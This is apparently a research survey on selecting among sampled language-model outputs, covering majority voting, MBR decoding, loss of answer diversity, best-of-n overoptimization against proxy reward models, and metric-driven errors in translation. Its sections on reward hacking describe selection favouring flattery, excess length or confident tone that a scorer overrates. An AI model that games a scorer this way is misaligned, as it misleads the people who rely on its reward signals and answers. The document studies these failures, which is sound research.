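The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes as the theoretical foundation of voting. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. In the 60/40 example, if A is correct, accuracy rises from 60% for a single sample to 98% for a vote of 101.

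A vote among sampled answers can pick the correct one even when most of the samples are wrong. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains that correct answers cluster, while errors are spread over many different answers. If a model solves a problem in only 30% of attempts, the correct answer still wins the vote as long as no single wrong answer is as common.

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, and the model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. Choosing the most common answer, however, gave the correct one for 45% of the problems.

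Errors can also cancel out in MBR decoding. Each sample, when it stands in for the correct answer, gives an estimate of how good a candidate is, and the method averages these estimates. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, compare this average with the score that people would give the candidate, and split the squared error into two parts:

error of the average estimate = bias − diversity

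Bias is the average squared error of the individual estimates, and diversity is their average squared distance from their own mean. Suppose people would rate a candidate 0.7. If two sampled estimates are both 0.5, bias is 0.04, diversity is zero, and the squared error of their mean is 0.04. If the estimates are 0.5 and 0.9, each is still off by 0.2, so bias is still 0.04, but diversity is also 0.04 and the error of their mean is zero.

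Kamigaito and colleagues also prove that developers cannot simply lower bias and raise diversity together, because the two terms share a component. When every estimate matches the human score, the estimates also match each other, which leaves no diversity. More samples do not necessarily help either, because redundant samples add little. If the samples are independent given the candidate that people would choose, extra samples never reduce the available information about that choice, but each adds less than the one before.

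This account explains why a varied pool can make MBR decoding more accurate, but the diversity it describes is disagreement between quality estimates. The method averages those estimates to pick one output, so users never see the disagreement. The account also assumes that each candidate has a single human score. If half of all readers would rate an answer 1 and the other half 0, the target score is 0.5, the same as for an answer that everyone finds mediocre.

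### The ceiling on voting

Bay and Yearick prove that, as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. They call this limit the modal ceiling. In the Llama data, accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 256 samples. When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, drawing more samples tends to make the vote worse, even though it makes the pool more likely to contain the right answer.

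Voting levels off at a higher accuracy for stronger models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it levelled off at 87% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and at 97% for the 70-billion-parameter version. In both cases, the sampled answers almost always included a correct one.

*Minority Sentinel*, which studies debates between several models, attributes failures of voting to correlated errors. This explanation is reasonable for votes among different models. Bay and Yearick cite an analysis of nine judge models whose errors overlapped so much that they were worth only about two independent votes. But repeated samples from one model are independent draws once the prompt is fixed, and Bay and Yearick found almost no extra correlation between attempts at the same problem in the same session. Voting among these samples fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and drawing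 more samples makes the vote more likely to select that answer.

Voting among samples can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared 64-sample votes with single samples on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 27.3% to 31.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

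These results are compatible because most losses are smaller than the biggest gains. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer, voting lowers its accuracy on that question by 10 points. If it is right 40% of the time and its errors scatter, voting can raise its accuracy by 60 points. Bahuguna counts any drop as harm, so the share of harmed questions exaggerates the practical damage. That share does show how often voting removes a less common answer that happens to be correct.

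In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested voting among only five samples, using two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. Compared with greedy decoding, voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of problems, depending on the model and test, and a wrong answer into a right one on 4% to 12.5%. Overall, voting raised accuracy in seven of eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other.

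The winning answer often lacked a majority, with at most two of the five votes on 72% of problems for the uncompressed Qwen model and 47% for the uncompressed Gemma model. Winners with at most two votes accounted for 80% to 90% of the cases in which voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In 42% to 67% of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five samples and lost the vote. In the rest, none of the samples was correct, so the vote did not cause the error. Comparing voting with greedy decoding makes it look more harmful than comparing it with single samples would. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so another set of random samples could give somewhat different rates.

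In Bahuguna's data, the size of the majority was a poor guide to which votes to trust. Even for the questions with the most agreement between samples, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. A rule that accepted a clear winner among eight samples, and otherwise took a vote among 64, was no more accurate than always voting with 64.

After writing out its reasoning, the Qwen model usually gave the letter of its chosen option a probability at least 700 million times that of the next option, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. The model's uncertainty appears as disagreement between samples, so someone who reads only one sample cannot see it.

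### When reasonable people disagree

Voting works on factual questions because correct answers tend to agree while mistakes vary. This doesn't hold for a question like the driver charge, where people who agree on the facts may still disagree about fairness or convenience. A model may still strongly favour one answer, perhaps because it was common in the training data or because the annotators liked it. Voting over more samples then identifies the model's most common view more reliably, but a larger majority is not evidence that the view is better.

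Even on factual questions, sampled answers can agree on a popular error as closely as on the truth. On TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that a vote of 16 samples was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every model they tested.

There is still a case for voting on contested questions. Two people who ask the same thing will usually get the same answer, which some developers may see as fairer than leaving it to chance. Voting also filters out odd answers that appear once in a hundred samples. Someone who asks once reads one answer with or without a vote, so the loss of variety affects the population of users more than any one of them. The drawback is that nearly all users read the same view, though little is lost if the most common answer already sets out the main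 positions fairly.

Making the samples more varied does not solve the problem. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) varied the prompts to get a wider range of samples. This improved best-of-n on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks, since a scorer can pick out one good answer even if it is rare. It brought no gain under majority voting, in theory or in experiments. The same arithmetic applies to viewpoints. If a developer's changes raise a minority view from 5% to 15% of samples, and a single rival view makes up the rest, the minority view will still lose almost every vote over a large number of samples.

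### Measuring what has been lost

To measure how much the answers to one prompt vary, a researcher has to run the whole selection procedure on that prompt many times, drawing a new pool of samples each time, and compare the selected outputs. Comparing one selected output from each of many prompts measures variety across prompts instead. A model could use a rich vocabulary across 1,000 prompts and still give the same answer to every user who asks the same question.

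When a prompt has two possible answers, voting with an odd number of samples reduces their variety unless the split is exactly even or one answer never appears. Best-of-n can increase variety. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the scorer prefers B. Best-of-6 returns A only when all six samples are A, so it gives A 53% of the time and B 47%. This raises the effective number of answers from 1.2 to 2.0. With more samples, B becomes dominant and variety falls again.

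Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, report a small measurement of variety across prompts. They studied models whose outputs carried a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets software detect machine-written text. They used a reward model to choose the higher-scoring of two samples (best-of-2) and computed the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, over the outputs for all prompts. The table compares these ratios with those for single samples under two kinds of watermark, Gumbel and KGW.

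| Model | Gumbel, one sample | Gumbel, best-of-2 | KGW, one sample | KGW, best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.1000 | 0.1034 | 0.1025 | 0.1056 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.1201 | 0.1132 | 0.1230 | 0.1184 |

The ratio rose by about 3% for Llama and fell by 4% to 6% for Phi-3. Verma and colleagues conclude that selection preserves variety across prompts and sometimes increases it. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only two models, selected from pools of only two outputs, and got opposite results for the two models. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words repeat, so a reward model that scores long answers higher could lower it without narrowing the vocabulary. The ratio also does not measure variety in viewpoints.

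Karouzos and colleagues found that a model's outputs can vary in wording even when they have lost variety in meaning. They examined 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with 7 billion parameters, to study the effect of post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on each of 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs varied in wording, meaning and logical content. They did not test how selection affects variety.

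The average distance in meaning between two outputs fell from 0.32 for the pretrained model to 0.12 for the version trained to reason at length and 0.11 for the version trained to answer directly. The effective number of different outputs fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. Variety of wording stayed level or increased. On a creative writing task, the reasoning version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so someone who checked only vocabulary would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

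The reasoning version lost the most variety on tasks where a range of views matters. On prompts from the preference dataset PRISM, the variety of meaning in its answers fell by 78%. But a model that detects contradictions still often flagged them among the 16 answers to a PRISM prompt. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected different stances or mere inconsistency. They stress that statistical spread is not the same as a range of perspectives, since varied outputs can still leave out a whole viewpoint and similar outputs can keep the differences that matter.

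Training therefore limits how much variety selection can still remove. On GSM8K, voting raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points but the reasoning version's by only 0.4, because that version's 16 answers were nearly always the same. A study of such a model might find that voting removes little variety, since training had already removed most of it. Turning off voting would do little to make this model's answers more varied.

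*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes another measure, which scores a set of answers by how well it covers the range of valid ones. Earlier work compared a model's answers with a desired distribution. That distribution is hard to define for open-ended questions, although surveys can provide one for opinions.

### Returning a set or matching a distribution

If variety is lost because only one answer is returned, a developer can return several. With MBR decoding, the developer could keep the candidates with the highest average utility, but these tend to be near-duplicates. In the driver-charge example, the top two are the two kinds of charge, and "no charge" is still missing.

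Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, propose two remedies. Diverse MBR chooses a set H of k outputs with the highest value of

sum of the average utilities in H − (λ/k) × sum of u(h, h′) over all ordered pairs in H

The second term penalises outputs that resemble each other, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the two charges have a combined utility of 1.08 and a penalty of 0.8λ. "No charge" and one of the charges have a combined utility of 0.94 and no penalty, so this pair scores higher when λ exceeds 0.175.

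The other method, k-medoids MBR, treats the task as clustering and picks k outputs so that every sample in the pool is as similar as possible to the nearest of them. With k = 2, it chooses "no charge" and one of the charges, and the developer has no penalty to tune. Counting the samples nearest to each output shows that one represents 40% of the pool and the other 60%. Without these counts, readers may take a list of two answers to mean that the model gives both equally often.

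Jinnai and colleagues tested both methods on translation, summarisation and several other tasks. When translating from German and Russian into English, Diverse MBR matched the average quality of ordinary sampling and a diversity-promoting search method while producing more varied sets of four translations. They measured variety by shared and distinct word sequences, so the results do not show whether the sets would cover different viewpoints.

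*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach and estimates how opinion is distributed in a population, without training on any survey answers. The method divides a country's population into groups by age and gender. A language model adds education, religion or ethnicity where they seem relevant to the question, and public statistics provide each group's share of the population. The model then writes several perspectives for each group. For each perspective, a model assigns a probability to every answer option, and the method averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups.

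They compared the results with real survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA, which covers 2,088 questions and 131 countries. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Across four open models, the method's distance was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on texts from different communities. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance fell from 0.355 to 0.268.

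A distance of 0.27 is still large, roughly that between an even split and a split of 80/20 or 85/15, depending on the base of the logarithm in the formula. Weighting every group equally gave slightly better estimates than weighting groups by their share of the population. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for the larger groups, so the averages may not reflect how opinions within each group combine. For one of the four models, training directly on survey results gave a clearly better match.

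Matching a population's views is the wrong aim for factual questions, because it would reproduce common misconceptions in proportion to their popularity. For contested questions, a developer with a good estimate of opinion must still decide what to show each user. Presenting the whole distribution keeps every view visible. Drawing one answer at random, weighted by its share, preserves the mix across users, but each user sees only one view. Returning the most popular answer would turn a 60/40 split in public opinion into 100/0.

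## Experiments with a simulated judge: when more candidates make results worse

Best-of-n raises the average score that chosen answers get from the scorer used to pick them. Whether those answers are also better depends on how closely the score tracks what people want from an answer. Researchers call the score the *proxy reward* and the quality it is meant to measure the *true reward*. *Overoptimization*, also known as reward hacking, occurs when developers select so hard on the proxy reward that the true reward levels off or falls.

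To measure overoptimization, researchers need a true reward for every candidate, and a pool may hold thousands. Having people judge them all would cost too much, so most experiments use a simulated judge.

### A large reward model in place of people

Researchers pick a large reward model, the "gold" model, and treat its scores as the true reward. They use it to choose the better response in many pairs, then train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these choices. Next, they run best-of-n with the proxy on new prompts and score each winning response with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any text, they can measure how the true reward changes as the number of candidates grows from one to tens of thousands.

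Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the proxies were trained on 90,000 of them. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model generated the candidates. As n grew, the average proxy reward kept rising, while the average gold reward rose and then fell.

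They found that a simple formula fits the gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in gold reward over single samples is then

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

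The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. In terms of n, this is a very slow decline. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
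| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

A developer who uses seven times the best n loses only 5% of the gain, though the extra samples cost money.

Larger proxies had a lower β, so more selection was possible before the gold reward began to fall. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. The size of the model that wrote the candidates mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

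Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with another gold model and proxies of only 44 million parameters. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and in some runs made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among annotators. They again found the rise and fall. They also note that selecting by a proxy can lower the true reward from the start, in which case a single unfiltered sample is best.

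### How the amount of comparison data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a share p of these responses is relevant to any given prompt. In this model, no method can gain more than

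σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Two limits produce this bound. The best of n independent normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and log n is close to the KL divergence, which explains the K in the bound. The other limit is the data, since M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others. About 2pM of those responses suit the prompt, so no method can do better than picking the best of them.

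To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they tried many values of n and recorded the highest average gold reward.

For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%, so the returns clearly diminish. The square root is less certain, because log M alone explained 99.0% and a statistical test could not distinguish the two for this proxy. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the test favoured the square root. Random noise that changed about a third of the labels lowered the fit to about 95% in the worst case, but the pattern remained.

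The returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM). Since K is roughly log n − 1 for best-of-n, a developer who doubles the number of training comparisons can roughly double n. But the rule doesn't set a starting value for n. Nobody knows p for a real model, and even if p were 1, their upper and lower bounds for 10,000 comparisons would put the useful limit on K between about 5 and 10 nats, or 400 to 54,000 candidates. A developer would still have to find the best n by testing different values on prompts with trusted labels.

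The theory sets an upper limit on the gain, which could either level off or fall beyond the best n. Aouad and colleagues warn of overoptimization and plot full reward curves for some proxies, but they fit their law only to the peaks and don't quantify any later drop. Their results therefore measure how much selection can achieve with a given amount of data. Gao and colleagues remain the better source on how much worse results get when n is too large.

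### Selecting for error

An imperfect proxy does not always make results worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This keeps the ranking correct, so best-of-n selects the same candidate as it would with the true reward.

Random error changes the ranking. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and that both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A candidate can then get a high proxy reward because its true reward is high or because its error is high, and selection favours both equally. On average, the winner among 16 candidates has a proxy reward of about 2.5, half from true reward and half from error.

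| Candidates | Proxy reward of the winner | True reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. With normally distributed errors, the real share of the apparent gain equals the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the error. If the error had three times the variance of the true reward, only a quarter of the apparent gain would be real.

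If the error is normal and independent, the true reward still rises with every increase in n. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so they conclude that such error cannot fully explain their results.

This kind of error can still shift values. Suppose the error is a bonus for flattery rather than random noise, and flattery is uncorrelated with true quality. Best-of-16 would still return answers that are 1.25 standard deviations better than average, but they would also be 1.25 standard deviations more flattering. Nearly half of them would be as flattering as the top 10% of single samples. An experimenter who measured only the gold reward would see steady improvement as n increased.

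### Rare large errors

For the true reward to fall, the highest-scoring responses must be worse on average than those ranked a little lower. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. The curve of true reward against n can have no more turning points than the curve of true reward against the reward quantile. (Unlike the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, this allows more than one turn.)

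Rare, very large errors can produce such a decline. Suppose a scorer always rates good answers above bad ones, except that a glitch gives one response in a thousand an enormous score, whatever its quality. Half of all responses are good. Best-of-4 returns a good answer 94% of the time, and best-of-16 does 99% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, the pool usually contains a glitched response, and the rate falls to 68%. With 10,000, it falls to 50%, the same as for a single sample. An error that affects one response in a thousand hardly matters until the pool approaches a thousand candidates, so a test with small pools would miss it.

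The *tail* of a distribution describes how common extreme values are. When a judge's errors are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a very high score almost always combines a good answer with a moderately lucky error. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from a single huge error, so it is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a selector that accepts only scores above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error brings the average true reward back to that of the base model. If the error is independent of the true reward and has light enough tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound.

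Gui and colleagues work out the cases in which true reward has a maximum and the error is independent of it:

- With normal errors, the true reward keeps rising towards its maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose extremes are more common, it levels off below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's t-distribution, it returns to the base average.

When they drop the assumption that errors are equally large for good and bad answers, even normally distributed errors can push the selected answer's true reward below that of a single sample. For example, suppose good answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. The scorer ranks a good answer above a bad one 67% of the time, so choosing between two candidates helps. But a bad answer is about 4,700 times likelier than a good one to score above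 6. With a thousand candidates, half of them good, the scorer almost always picks a bad answer.

Developers usually judge reward models by how often they order pairs correctly, but a model that does well on this measure can still make results worse as the number of candidates grows. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, this happened with a scorer that ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Real reward models may have fairly light tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models gave to random strings of tokens, and that one of them gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distributions were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous case. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a million responses. Their reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of true quality,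 and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice.

### Scorers that are wrong about unusual outputs

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to another cause. A reward model learns from ordinary responses, and the patterns it learns may not hold for the extraordinary ones that best-of-n selects from a large pool. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues mention having seen optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

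Best-of-n can make results worse even when the proxy reward is wrong about only a small share of responses. Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top few percent, where higher proxy scores meant lower true reward. As n increased, the true reward of the selected response first rose and then collapsed.

Gui and colleagues found that more candidates can also make results worse with a real reward model. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each problem in a mathematics test, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in how often the top-scored answer was correct. When one of them saw only the answers, that rate peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Masking the question while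 keeping the usual format removed nearly all of the drop, so the unfamiliar format seems to have caused it more than the missing information did.

These errors are systematic, so they can shift the values that the selected answers express as well as their quality. For example, if a scorer overrates an unusually confident tone, the shift may appear only once the pool is large enough to contain answers with that tone.

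### Declines on tasks with checkable answers

A decline measured by a gold model might be an artefact of that model. Mathematics and programming problems provide a check, because the true reward is whether the answer is correct.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n with 8,192 candidates from Microsoft's small model Phi-3-Mini. For each of four reward models, the table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with single samples. The tests were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and MMLU questions on mathematics and chemistry.

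| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With the smallest reward model, selecting from smaller pools improved the answers to GSM8K, but selecting from a larger pool made them worse than no selection. The loss on MMLU was within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, selecting from even 8,192 candidates clearly improved results on every test. These figures don't show whether a smaller pool would have improved them more.

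Gui and colleagues looked for declines in correctness across 65 combinations of tasks and reward models, with 32 responses per prompt. They found few, all in programming. Gao and colleagues used much larger pools, so these results provide little evidence about what happens with thousands of candidates. They suggest, however, that developers who draw a few dozen samples and use a good reward model will often see no decline.

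### The dispute over whether best-of-n is a poor method

Two theoretical papers, both co-authored by Adam Block, reach opposite conclusions about best-of-n because they measure success differently.

Huang and colleagues use the average true reward. Their result depends on the typical size of the scorer's error on single samples, ε, and on *coverage*, C, which measures how rare good answers are under the base distribution. If the aim is to do as well as the best tenth of single samples, C is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of that aim by at most

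C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because best-of-n can make any response up to n times as likely, including one the scorer badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.11 for 100 candidates, 0.04 for 500 and 0.10 for 10,000.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the best guarantee any method could give is about ε√C, or 0.003 in this example. They construct problems on which best-of-n cannot come close to this guarantee for any n, and present an algorithm that can.

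Sriraman and Block, whose paper appeared at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, object that an average true reward often has little meaning, because annotators say which of two answers is better without scoring either one. They therefore measure success by win rate, here the chance that the selected answer is truly better than a fresh single sample, and measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair of answers wrongly. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor. They also show that Huang and colleagues' algorithm can do much worse than a simple alternative.

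An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose single samples all have a true reward close to 0. Selector A returns an answer worth 1 in 95% of cases and one worth −50 in 5%. Selector B returns an answer worth 1 in 70% of cases and one worth −1 in 30%. Selector A has the higher win rate (95% against 70%) but the lower average reward (−1.55 against 0.40), because win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer that is slightly worse than usual.

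The measures of scorer error differ in a similar way. Adding a constant to every score makes Huang and colleagues' squared error large, even though best-of-n still picks the same answers, while Sriraman and Block's pairwise error stays at zero. But the pairwise error doesn't distinguish between confusing two nearly equal answers and confusing a good answer with a disastrous one.

The two papers do not formally contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block note. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues tested only answers of this kind, so their experiments cannot settle the dispute for open-ended answers.

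Win rate seems a reasonable measure when answers differ mainly in style or helpfulness. Average reward is more informative for traits that are rare but harmful, such as dangerous medical advice, provided someone can say how bad the harm is. According to both papers, too many candidates can make results worse.

### One score for every value

A gold model reduces everything about an answer to one number. When this number falls, the answers have less of something that the gold model scores highly, but the curve does not show what. They may have become less accurate, more flattering or too long, and each problem would need a different remedy.

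A steady gold reward is also no evidence that values have stayed the same. In the invented curve above, going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the gain only from 0.90 to 0.99. Over the same range, the hedging trait from the earlier section on the mathematics of selection falls from 17% of answers to 5%. The curve will not show this change if hedging is unrelated to the gold score, or if a loss in one trait cancels a gain in another.

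The gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about a pothole that lets water through and damages vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, more than it gave the correct one. Gao and colleagues caution that single prompts are much noisier than the averages, but the example shows that a higher gold score does not guarantee a better answer.

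Such faults are hard to detect within this design because the proxy learns from the gold model's choices. If the gold model overrates a confident tone, the proxy will tend to learn the same bias, and selecting for confidence will count as a gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because the experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Studies in which people judge the selected outputs, as in some machine translation research, can detect this second gap.

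Researchers could learn more about values by labeling some of the responses in Khalaf and colleagues' existing dataset for flattery, refusals or political stance. They could then see which traits change before the gold reward peaks, when the usual curve gives no reason for concern.

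## Human evaluation of translations chosen by a metric

Research on machine translation can show whether people also find the highest-scoring candidates better, which simulated judges do not show. For years, translation researchers have used learned metrics to choose among candidates, and professional raters regularly evaluate the results. Rating a translation is also a narrower task than rating a chat answer. The source text determines most of what a correct translation has to convey, so a rater can point to the exact words that are wrong.

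### How people rate translations

MQM raters mark each error and record its severity and type, such as accuracy or fluency. The usual weighting adds 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so lower totals are better. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is quicker. Raters mark errors as minor or major without recording their type, then score the whole text from 0 to 100. In the WMT25 competition, professional annotators used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

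Human ratings are closer to the true reward than a gold reward model's scores, but they depend on the evaluation scheme. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different schemes rank translation systems inconsistently. Traditional schemes give most weight to accuracy, on which machine translations now score above human reference translations. A scheme that only counts errors may not distinguish a correct but stilted translation from a good one.

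In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), raters preferred MBR decoding with BLEURT, a learned metric, to beam search, a standard method that follows several partial translations at once to find a highly probable one. But Müller and Sennrich had already found in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) that MBR outputs tend to be too short and to overuse common words, and they attributed both tendencies to the utility metrics. The two findings are compatible because a translation can be better overall and still have more of a particular fault.

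### Errors that a metric barely counts

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for faults in metrics by using them to select translations. They trained one model to translate from German to English and another from English to German, then drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction. They ran MBR decoding on these samples with four utility metrics: BLEU and chrF++, which count matching words or characters, and two versions of the learned metric COMET, from 2020 and 2021.

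For one German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970, MBR decoding returned a translation with the correct year when it used chrF++ as the utility, but one with 1980 when it used COMET. In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the correct number, so the error did not come from a consensus among them.

To see how common this was, Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each selected translation with those in the source and checked mismatches by hand. For names, they scored the overlap between people named in the selected translation and those named in a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

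| Utility metric | Wrong numbers | Name overlap, into English | Name overlap, into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65 | 63 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 68 | 62 |
| COMET (2020) | 7.2% | 65 | 54 |
| COMET (2021) | 16.6% | 58 | 53 |

A second human translator scored 74 and 78 for name overlap, so a score below 100 does not always mean an error. Beam search scored 72 and 70, higher than all four utilities.

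Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much the 2020 version of COMET penalises a wrong number. They took a correct translation, changed one detail, and recorded how far its average utility against the 100 samples fell. Changing a number lowered it by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a legitimate difference in wording could easily outweigh a wrong number. Comparing against human references instead of samples made all the penalties larger, but the penalty for changing a number was still about a fifth of the penalty for changing a noun.

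MBR decoding could therefore select translations with wrong numbers even if COMET did not favour them. Wrong numbers affected the COMET score so little that other features of the sentence determined which translation was selected. If wrong numbers had no effect on the ranking, they would stay at their base rate, the rate found in single samples. Amrhein and Sennrich compared utilities with each other and with beam search, but not with single samples, so 16.6% could be above or below the base rate. Their results show that the choice of metric can nearly quadruple an error rate, but not how far selection shifted the outputs from the base distribution.

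Making COMET more sensitive to errors in numbers and names was difficult. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 examples with altered numbers and names to its training data, each with a reduced score. With the strongest penalty, the score for matching numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in translations into English, but only from 89.1 to 90.2 in translations into German, where chrF++ reached 93.4. The correlation between COMET's scores for whole systems and human ratings changed by no more than 0.006 on average, so a developer comparing the old and new versions by this measure would have seen almost no difference.

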